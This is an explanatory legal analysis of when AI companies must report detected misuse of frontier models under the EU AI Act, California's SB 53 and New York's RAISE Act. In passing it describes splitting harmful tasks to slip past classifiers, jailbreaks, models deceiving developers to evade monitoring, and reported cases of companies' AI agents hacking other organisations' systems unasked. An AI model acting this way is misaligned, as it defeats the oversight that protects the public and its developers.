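# When AI companies must report detected misuse under EU, California and New York law

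## Which companies must report, and how they detect misuse

A person misuses an AI model by using it for a harmful purpose, such as fraud, hacking, espionage or an attempt to build a weapon. The companies that run the most capable models regularly catch people doing this, and until recently they largely decided for themselves whether to tell anyone outside the company. Three laws now limit that freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, creates a similar duty to report to a state agency, as does New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature rewrote in March 2026.

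All three laws require companies to report an "incident", which each law defines mostly by the harm that followed. Discovering misuse is therefore not reportable in itself, and a company can detect and stop a serious attempt at a crime without having to report it to the government.

### How a company finds out

Most detection begins with a classifier, a program the company trains to sort text into categories, such as ordinary chemistry questions and requests for nerve-agent synthesis. The company can run it on what the user types, what the main model writes, or both. Some classifiers run while the model is still writing its answer and can cut it off. Others search stored conversations later for patterns across many chats. Any sensitivity setting involves a tradeoff, since a strict one blocks legitimate questions from pharmacology students and a loose one misses people who split a harmful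 task into harmless-looking pieces. A flag doesn't prove misuse, and in difficult cases a human reviewer has to decide what it means.

The larger companies also employ threat-intelligence teams. These teams start from a flag or a known detail about an attacker, such as an email address, a server or a piece of malware, and trace the other accounts connected to it. They can sometimes link an account to a known criminal group or a government, which no classifier can do by scoring a single conversation. Companies also learn of misuse from victims, security researchers, other AI companies and the police. These tips often arrive after the harm, which has some legal significance because the reporting deadlines in California and New York run from what the company has learned, not from the day of the event.

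Detection has large gaps. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing the prompts. Contracts with business customers may also restrict how long a company keeps conversations or who may read them. A long public record of detected misuse can therefore reflect careful monitoring as much as a dangerous product.

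### What it can do next

The mildest response to misuse is to refuse the request, which leaves the user free to rephrase it. A company can also ban the account, though the user may open another or move to a competitor's model. It can pass information to the police, the victims or other AI companies. It can also publish a threat report, as OpenAI and Anthropic occasionally do, choosing when to publish and which cases to include, usually without names.

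The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act ordinarily leave all of these steps to the company's judgement, but other laws may not. For instance, US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house.

A legal incident report, by contrast, goes to an agency and is not available to the public. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these reports from the state's public records law, and the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same exemption. Each state agency will issue only an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A company might publish a detailed threat report about an event that no law required it to report, and file a confidential report about another event that the public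 never hears of.

### Reporting, warning and reassessing

It is easy to run together three duties that a company may owe after it finds misuse. They have different triggers and different recipients.

The first duty is to report an incident to a regulator. In the EU, this is one of four obligations that Article 55 of the AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2025), lists the others as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and keeping the models secure. In California the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and in New York it will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Both state forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company's internal use of the model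 was involved. Members of the public can also file reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page already links to a portal for them.

Both state laws require a developer to warn an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours of learning that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term is the laws' name for a reportable event. An imminent danger alone does not trigger this duty. If a user describes a shooting he plans for tomorrow, the danger is imminent, but on this wording there is no critical safety incident, so the duty does not apply.

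The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reaches much the same reading by considering when an employee could claim legal protection for revealing that a company had missed the 24-hour deadline. It concludes that this will probably require harm that has already happened, with more to come. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer, because that can count as an incident before anyone is hurt. The Institute also notes that SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but does not require companies to report such a danger to Cal OES. In the EU, none of the four Article 55 obligations is a duty to warn the police.

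Reassessment means checking again whether a model's risks are still acceptable and its safeguards still adequate. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, treats reassessment as continuous. According to CSET, signatories monitor a model after release and use what they learn to update their analysis of its risks. The state laws address reassessment through the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer publishes how it measures dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and decides when to revisit both. The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

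Misuse that harmed nobody can still show that a safeguard is failing, so it can call for a reassessment even when it doesn't call for a report. Little of this reassessment work reaches the state agencies. Large developers send them summaries, normally every three months, but these cover catastrophic risk from the company's *internal* use of its models and have no obvious place for what a company learns from its customers' misuse.

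### Which companies and models the laws cover

All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for how dangerous the model could be. The threshold in California and New York is ten times the EU's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Same as California, if the model's development, deployment or operation is at least partly in New York |
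| Who must report incidents | The provider | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue |
| Who must keep a risk framework | The provider | Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) | Large frontier developers (same test) |
| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a provider can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Article 55 duties and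 prove compliance another way. When the Code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support and Meta declined to sign.

Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), so a model can cross the threshold even if its original training run stayed below it. The revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a small developer can become a large one if a company with more revenue buys it.

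Firms that only use, license, host or build on someone else's model fall outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and California's definition of a developer also excludes them. A start-up that runs a tutoring service on OpenAI's model and catches a customer misusing it does not have to report the misuse to either state, though OpenAI might. Specialised systems are also excluded, because a foundation model must by definition be general in its output. This probably rules out most protein-design tools, however much compute went into them.

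The two states' laws differ slightly in whom they cover. New York exempts universities that do academic research on AI, but California does not. California's SB 53 also does not expressly limit its coverage to models with a link to the state, so it may reach developers elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards both laws as prime targets.

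### The doubt over 10^26 operations

The European threshold of 10^25 operations almost certainly covers the main companies. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the compute used to train published models, had identified 33 models above the threshold, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and others. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above it.

It is much less clear which companies meet the state threshold. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that of the two, only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. Its list did not include Google or Anthropic.

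The words "publicly known" matter a great deal because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, cost or test scores. Epoch AI checked its score-based method against models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5×10^26 operations, with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which includes values on both sides of the legal threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4×10^25, below the threshold, and for xAI's Grok-3 it was 4.6×10^26, well above. Newer models don't always use more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4, although testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better.

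Anthropic's conduct does not fit the January list. In December 2025 it called itself a frontier AI developer and published a framework under SB 53, which requires one only from large frontier developers. It is unclear from its announcement whether Anthropic knew it was over the threshold or chose to comply without being obliged to.

The list has very likely grown since January, but there is still little public evidence for any particular model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected by extrapolation that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, or about 10 in its conservative scenario. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

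Two official steps may make it clearer which companies are covered. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statements its law requires, which should at least show which companies consider themselves covered.

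The state reporting duty depends on the model as well as the company. A frontier developer must report incidents that involve "its frontier models". No state report is due if someone does the same damage with one of the company's older or cheaper models that falls below 10^26 operations. California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily, but New York's text does not.

Smaller models are not always safer. Maldonado observes that distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's law as first signed covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. A model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimated at 2.1×10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold but below those of California and New York. If it was on the EU market before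 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply there.

Several of the best-documented cases date from 2025, before SB 53 applied, and all of them predate the start of the RAISE Act. The companies often had no obligations under these laws at the time, so asking what they had to do then reveals little about how the laws will work. It is more useful to ask what the laws as now written would require if the same events happened again with a model they cover.

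## The EU test: a serious incident requires one of four harms

Under the AI Act, a provider must report misuse only if it amounts to a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
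- someone breaches a duty in EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

An incident qualifies only if the harm happens. An attempt that fails, or that the company stops, does not qualify, however dangerous it was. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, so a single death is enough.

The most detailed official reading of this definition is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025. The draft explains when providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. It expressly excludes reports under Article 55, but both reporting duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so the draft is still useful evidence of how the Commission understands the wording.

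### "Incident or malfunctioning" and "directly or indirectly"

The Act does not define "incident". After comparing other EU laws, the Commission describes an incident in its draft Article 73 guidance as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. It says a malfunction occurs when a system does not work as intended or falls short of the performance its provider has documented, whether in its intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Commission does not strictly separate the two terms. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. All of these are problems with the software itself, rather than cases of a person deliberately using working software to do harm.

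The incident must also cause the harm. The Commission's test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the incident. This test seems fairly easy to meet. A fraudster who uses a model to write his emails might have committed fraud without it, but perhaps not against the same victims or for the same sums. A company could argue that its model gave him no uplift, meaning extra ability compared with other sources of help, but that alone might not show that this particular fraud would have happened anyway.

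Indirect causes count too. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. The system's error counts as a cause in both cases, even though a person made the final decision. But the doctor and the lender act in good faith, and the draft has no example in which the person who acts on the system's output is a criminal.

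The draft also treats a system as causing harm only when people use it for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use". Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The exclusion is unlikely to remove most crime from the duty, because it would mainly help a company with uses that nobody in the industry had thought of. A company that tests whether its model can help hackers, and then trains a classifier to catch them, has plainly foreseen hacking.

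### The four harms

Harm to health is the simplest of the four. The draft Article 73 guidance counts life-threatening injuries, impairment of a bodily function (even if temporary), conditions that require hospital treatment, and psychological illness serious enough to keep someone from significant life activities. Injuries from a serious assault would meet this test, so a dispute over a violent user would probably be about the model's part in the attack rather than how severe the injuries were.

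Infrastructure is "critical" if it is necessary for an essential service, a definition the Act takes from the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it might threaten lives or basic supplies. Its examples of irreversible effects include the need to rebuild physical installations, contamination of water or soil, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore.

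The requirement that a disruption be irreversible excludes many incidents. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If it shuts down a hospital's computers for a week and the hospital restores everything from backups, the disruption is serious but, on the Commission's reading, reversible. If patient records are permanently lost, the disruption qualifies, and if a patient dies because of the shutdown, the health category also applies. The Commission expects an initial report even when a provider cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent. It also treats a victim's report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as evidence that a disruption was serious, but not that it was irreversible.

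The Commission reads the fundamental rights category narrowly, although it looks the widest because Article 3(49) does not attach the word "serious" to it. The Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive information that calls for no action. Its examples are recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that shuts out certain neighbourhoods, and biometric systems that often misidentify people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

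The Charter also protects personal data, so this category of harm is important for espionage. Intruders who copy millions of records and damage nothing have probably not harmed anyone's health, property or infrastructure in the sense of Article 3(49), but they may well have broken EU data protection law on a large scale. It is uncertain whether that counts, because in the Commission's examples the AI system itself discriminates or makes the error, and the draft does not discuss infringements by criminals who use an AI system.

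Under the draft, harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission would also consider whether the loss is permanent, whether the property has cultural value, and how far the loss affects people's livelihoods. Most of these criteria fit physical damage better than financial loss. The draft does not specify whether stolen money is "property", so it is unclear whether AI-assisted fraud would count, although the livelihood criterion would support treating the loss of a victim's savings as serious.

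The Commission draws on EU environmental law to assess environmental harm, considering its extent, duration and reversibility. If a user released a toxic chemical with a model's help, the incident could meet this test even if nobody was injured.

### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must report without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Because tracking and documenting are separate obligations, a provider must be able to learn of incidents as well as report them.

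Article 3(49), however, refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around it, with an interface, instructions and often extra filters. The difference hardly matters when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but it matters more when a software firm licenses a model and builds a medical assistant on it. The firm is then likely to hear about an injured patient first, and the developer may have seen only the prompts, or nothing. Taken literally, the definition could even mean that a model alone never has a serious incident, and Article 55(1)(c) would then cover almost nothing.

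Paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) applies the definition of a serious incident to models by replacing "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model". It keeps the four harms unchanged. An incident or malfunctioning of a model is therefore serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of those harms, including through another company's product. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

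### Whether deliberate misuse can be an "incident"

Changing "system" to "model" leaves open what counts as an incident. On a narrow reading, something must go wrong with the model itself. If a criminal asks a model to translate a threatening letter and it does so accurately, the model has worked, so there is no incident. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation, which fits this reading, as do all its examples. A practical argument for the narrow reading is that a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot trace every crime in which its chatbot played a small part.

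Even the narrow reading covers much of the misuse that worries governments. Providers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or malware. If a user words a request so that it gets past the refusal (a jailbreak), the model has failed to perform as its provider intended, and the Commission's account of a malfunction includes failures under foreseeable misuse. The narrow reading leaves out help that looked harmless when the model gave it. That is still a large gap, because attackers can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

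The broader reading rests partly on the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Recital 115, which concerns the Article 55 duties, provides for a report where the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident despite the provider's efforts to prevent risks. "Use" has no qualifier, so it can include use by a criminal, and the recital does not require the model to have failed.

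Recital 110 describes the systemic risks that Article 55 is meant to control. It recognises that conditions of misuse influence those risks, and its listed concerns include intentional misuse, offensive cyber capabilities and easier access to chemical and biological weapons. It supports the broader reading less directly, because it deals with risks rather than incidents. The support comes from the purpose of Article 55, which makes providers assess and reduce the risk that people will misuse their models. It would be strange if providers had no duty to tell the regulator when such misuse led to deaths.

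Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A company that preferred the narrow reading could argue that Recital 115 describes what may cause a serious incident and leaves Article 3(49) to define the term. This reading is possible but strained, because the article refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", and "incident" adds little if it means only a malfunction. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the Commission quotes in its draft and tries to follow where possible, lists the "development, use or malfunction" of a system as separate possibilities.

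*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also favours the broader reading. Its test for a report is whether the "involvement" of a signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, does not use the word "malfunction". It does require an account of any "failures or circumventions" of the model's safeguards, and a circumvention is normally something a hostile user does.

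Together, these texts make it likely that misuse is reportable once it has led to one of the four harms. The argument for this is strongest when a user defeated a safeguard and weakest when the model gave ordinary help to a user who showed no sign of a harmful purpose. The Court of Justice has not explicitly confirmed this reading, and apparently neither has the Commission. Most of the Commission's known comments in 2026 on particular incidents concern companies' own AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without being asked to.

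### What signatories promise in Commitment 9

Under Commitment 9, signatories agree to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and to commit resources in proportion to an incident's severity and their model's part in it. Samwald and colleagues explain that this work has to start before an incident, because the relevant information is often scattered and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. With misuse, much of that information is in conversation logs. A company that deletes logs after a few weeks may not be able to tell what a user asked for if the police call six months later.

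Besides doing their own monitoring, signatories agree to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, companies that build on their models, and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. The Code does not specify how often a company must search these sources or how many people should do it.

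A report has nine elements. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The remaining two items are a root cause analysis and a description of related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed. Both items are due by the final report. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap and sends updates until it has resolved the incident. It may redact what other EU law prevents it from sharing, and it must keep the documentation for at least five years.

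Near misses appear only in the ninth element. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A signatory includes data on near misses if it can reasonably assume they are connected to a serious incident that did occur. If a company bans forty accounts over several months for seeking help with the same poison, and nobody is harmed, it has no serious incident to report. If a forty-first user gets that help and kills someone with the poison, the forty earlier attempts belong in the report on that death. Until then, Commitment 9 does not entitle the AI Office to hear about them, though near misses can require a signatory to reassess its risks under other parts of the Code.

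Under the Code, a signatory must report if it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm, or if it can "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is one. The deadline depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that reads about a bombing and then finds the suspect's questions about detonators in its logs would probably have enough to report, even if it could not yet tell whether he had used the answers. Suspicion is enough only for the link between model and harm, so this standard does not require a company to report harm that it only fears may happen. Samwald and colleagues also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report while the facts are still uncertain.

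### Cyberattacks

The Code goes beyond Article 3(49) most clearly on hacking. A cyberattack is not one of the four harms, but the Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, alongside those for deaths, damaged infrastructure and the other listed harms. These breaches include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

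The two texts can be reconciled if the extra deadline governs only timing, so that a company must report a breach only if it causes one of the four harms. The Code's glossary gives this reading some support, because it provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. But the extra category would then add very little, since the harms already have deadlines.

The European Commission takes a wider view of the Article 55 reporting duty. In paragraph 103 of its guidelines, it includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and mentions the four harms separately. Its reason is that such breaches may affect two other Article 55 duties, to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure. That is a weak basis for expanding a statutory definition, and a provider could challenge it in court.

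The Commission's wording clearly covers the theft of a model's weights, which is a breach related to the model. It less clearly covers a criminal using the model to break into a bank, because the breach is then in the bank's systems. The Code more clearly covers such an attack, because its test is whether the model's involvement led to the breach. Neither document specifies how severe a breach must be to count as serious.

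Companies have not treated every security incident as reportable. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about its agents' use of a German wiki for software developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four researchers had found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had edited 4,584 of the wiki's pages, using the site as a shared noticeboard, and that some had tried to exploit its security flaws. The incident does not obviously involve any of the four harms. OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another security incident, which the Commission calls "RubyGems", but had filed no formal report, a spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). According to the article, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

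The guidelines encourage early informal contact, but it does not replace the report that Article 55 requires. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' break-ins before the public knew (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

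By mid-October, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, and lawyers were disputing the Act's reach. A decision could clarify when a cyber breach counts as a serious incident, but it might not settle when companies must report misuse, because no customer in these cases set out to do harm.

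### Official guidance and companies outside the Code

The Commission has published more on how to report than on what to report. On 4 November 2025 it issued a template for Article 55(1)(c) reports, whose fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and help providers keep the Code's commitments. It differs from the form attached to the Commission's September draft, which is for high-risk systems. Providers send the completed report through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for documents.

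The September draft gives little help with general-purpose models. For these it refers readers back to the Code and the July 2025 guidelines, and several of its lists of examples are unfinished. The consultation on it closed on 7 November 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026. A final version may keep the same scope and leave the question of deliberate misuse of a model unresolved.

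The AI Office has come closest to that question in its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026. Some concerned how providers monitor their models after public release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers could show the AI Office how much misuse companies detect. But a request for information is a way to check compliance and does not establish which detected cases a company should have reported.

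Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, are not bound by Commitment 9. The law itself requires them to report without undue delay, but it does not list nine elements, set a number of days or use a "reasonable likelihood" standard. The European Commission suggests that they prove compliance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps, and it warns that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

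A company that has not signed the Code is therefore freer to argue that misuse of a properly working model is not an incident, or that a cyberattack causing none of the four harms is not serious. The first argument probably conflicts with the recitals, and the second conflicts with the Commission's published interpretation. Both arguments would be harder for a signatory to make, because the Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Code's wording on both points is broader than the Act's.

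## The California and New York test: a critical safety incident

Under the EU's definition, a single death can make misuse reportable, but California and New York set a much higher threshold. Both states require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", whose definition New York took almost word for word from California's SB 53. The part of the definition most relevant to misuse is ambiguous, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a company must report a chemical attack that injures a dozen people.

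### Which incidents can involve misuse

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

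Someone who steals a model's weights and then hurts a person with the stolen copy would cause a reportable incident. This category does not cover a customer who types harmful requests into a chatbot, because the customer never accesses the weights. It also does not cover someone who downloads weights that the developer chose to publish, because that person has permission to do so.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. The phrase most naturally means that a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. A jailbroken model escapes some of its developer's restrictions, but the user is still directing it. Lawyers have reason to dispute this reading, because a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. If jailbreaks counted, a great deal of violent misuse would become reportable. That would stretch the phrase well beyond its natural meaning and make the much higher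 threshold for catastrophic risk largely redundant.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. A user could conceivably cause such an incident by telling a model to disguise its answers so that the company's classifiers miss them, because the definition does not expressly require the model to act on its own initiative. But the deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and most hidden fraud or hacking would not show that.

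The remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, fits misuse much better. It covers, among other dangers, a model that helps someone make a weapon, which implies a user who wants one. The legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces with the act, list "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions, and give AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as examples. A company can still argue in the EU that an "incident" means a malfunction, but that argument would have little chance in California, where it is unclear how much harm the misuse must cause.

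### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or damages or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three listed things in that incident.

The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would exceed it. SB 53 does not define "serious injury." An earlier version of the bill had a threshold of 100 deaths, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

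California defines property as tangible or intangible, so its definition is clearer on theft than the European Commission's draft guidance, which does not specify whether stolen money is property. Stolen money or trade secrets worth $2 billion could exceed the California threshold, but a $2 billion fall in the victim's share price would not count, because SB 53 excludes the loss of value of equity.

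The losses must also come from one incident, so a company does not add up all the losses that criminals cause with its model. If a gang used a model to commit 20,000 frauds that cost their victims $60,000 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that one automated campaign is one incident, especially if a single agent ran all of it. SB 53 does not define the word "incident" by itself, so either reading could be right.

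#### What the model must do

The model must do at least one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

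The item on help with weapons most clearly describes misuse, but it covers only four types of weapon. If a user planned a bombing with a model's help and killed 80 people with ordinary explosives, SB 53 would probably not require a report, however expert the help was. The same is true of a mass shooting. In both cases a human commits the murders, and the model only gives advice.

The item on cyberattacks and other crimes covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so, oddly, a company is less likely to have to report a criminal who supervises the model closely. A hacker who approves each step of an attack provides human oversight, so his attack falls outside the definition even if it causes $5 billion in damage. A hacker who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to run may well fall inside it. Many real attacks will be in between, with a person choosing the targets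 and the model doing most of the work, and SB 53 does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful".

A user who jailbreaks a model evades the developer's restrictions, using the model as a tool. The argument that the model itself evades its developer's control therefore has the same weakness as the argument that a jailbreak is a loss of control.

#### Material contribution and public information

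SB 53 does not define "materially contribute" either. In ordinary legal usage, a contribution can be material without being the only cause or the main one. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must make the contribution, and offering a model to the public is deployment. The developer therefore doesn't have to know about the attacker or want the attack to succeed. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion would probably apply if a model only tidied up the instructions for malware that somebody else wrote.

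The exclusion for public information matters more. A risk is not catastrophic if it comes from information in the model's output that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, the exclusion applies if a chatbot gives a user a nerve agent's chemical formula that is also in a reference book. A company can't rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, because the other source cannot be a foundation model.

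Help that combines public facts in a new way is harder to judge. For example, a model might combine public facts from 50 scattered papers into a working but previously unpublished procedure for making a toxin. Or a user might describe a failed reaction, and the model might work out what went wrong with his equipment. No textbook contains that diagnosis, although any graduate student may know the chemistry behind it.

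The best evidence of the drafters' intent is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. *SB 53* contrasts a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a model that can synthesise the information and guide the user through making one. It connects the definition to advice from the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The group told lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This is close to the idea of uplift, and it suggests that a tailored procedure or diagnosis should not count as public information merely because the information behind it is public.

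The exclusion can remove the duty to report, however many people die. If a user killed 200 people with a recipe that the model had repeated from a public website, and the model gave no other help, the company could argue that there was never a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It would need to compare the conversation with publicly available information, and might have to ask weapons experts to do so.

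### Must the harm itself be catastrophic?

A catastrophic risk is defined by what might happen, so the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers what has already happened, has two plausible meanings. On the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so a company reports only if the harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion. On the wide reading, the risk must be that large but the harm can be smaller, so a company must report once the danger has begun to materialise and has hurt someone.

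In a hypothetical attack, a man uses a frontier model to make a toxic gas. The model gives him expert advice that he could not have found in public sources, and this solves problems he had been unable to solve himself. He releases the gas in a railway station, seriously injuring 12 people. The weapon is chemical, there is only one incident and the model contributed materially, so the only doubt is whether 12 victims are enough to meet the test.

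On the narrow reading, the company has nothing to report, because 12 is far below the threshold. On the wide reading, it must report if the gas attack was an instance of a risk to more than 50 people. Both readings require a report if the gas seriously injures 60 people. Neither requires one if police arrest the man before he releases the gas, because nobody has suffered harm. The readings differ for successful attacks that hurt between one and 50 people, or that destroy property worth $1 billion or less.

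#### The case for the narrow reading

The narrow reading gives "materialization" its simplest meaning, that a risk materialises when the thing risked happens. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, a disaster with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in losses, so the risk has not materialised until such a disaster happens. An attack that injures 12 people would not meet that definition.

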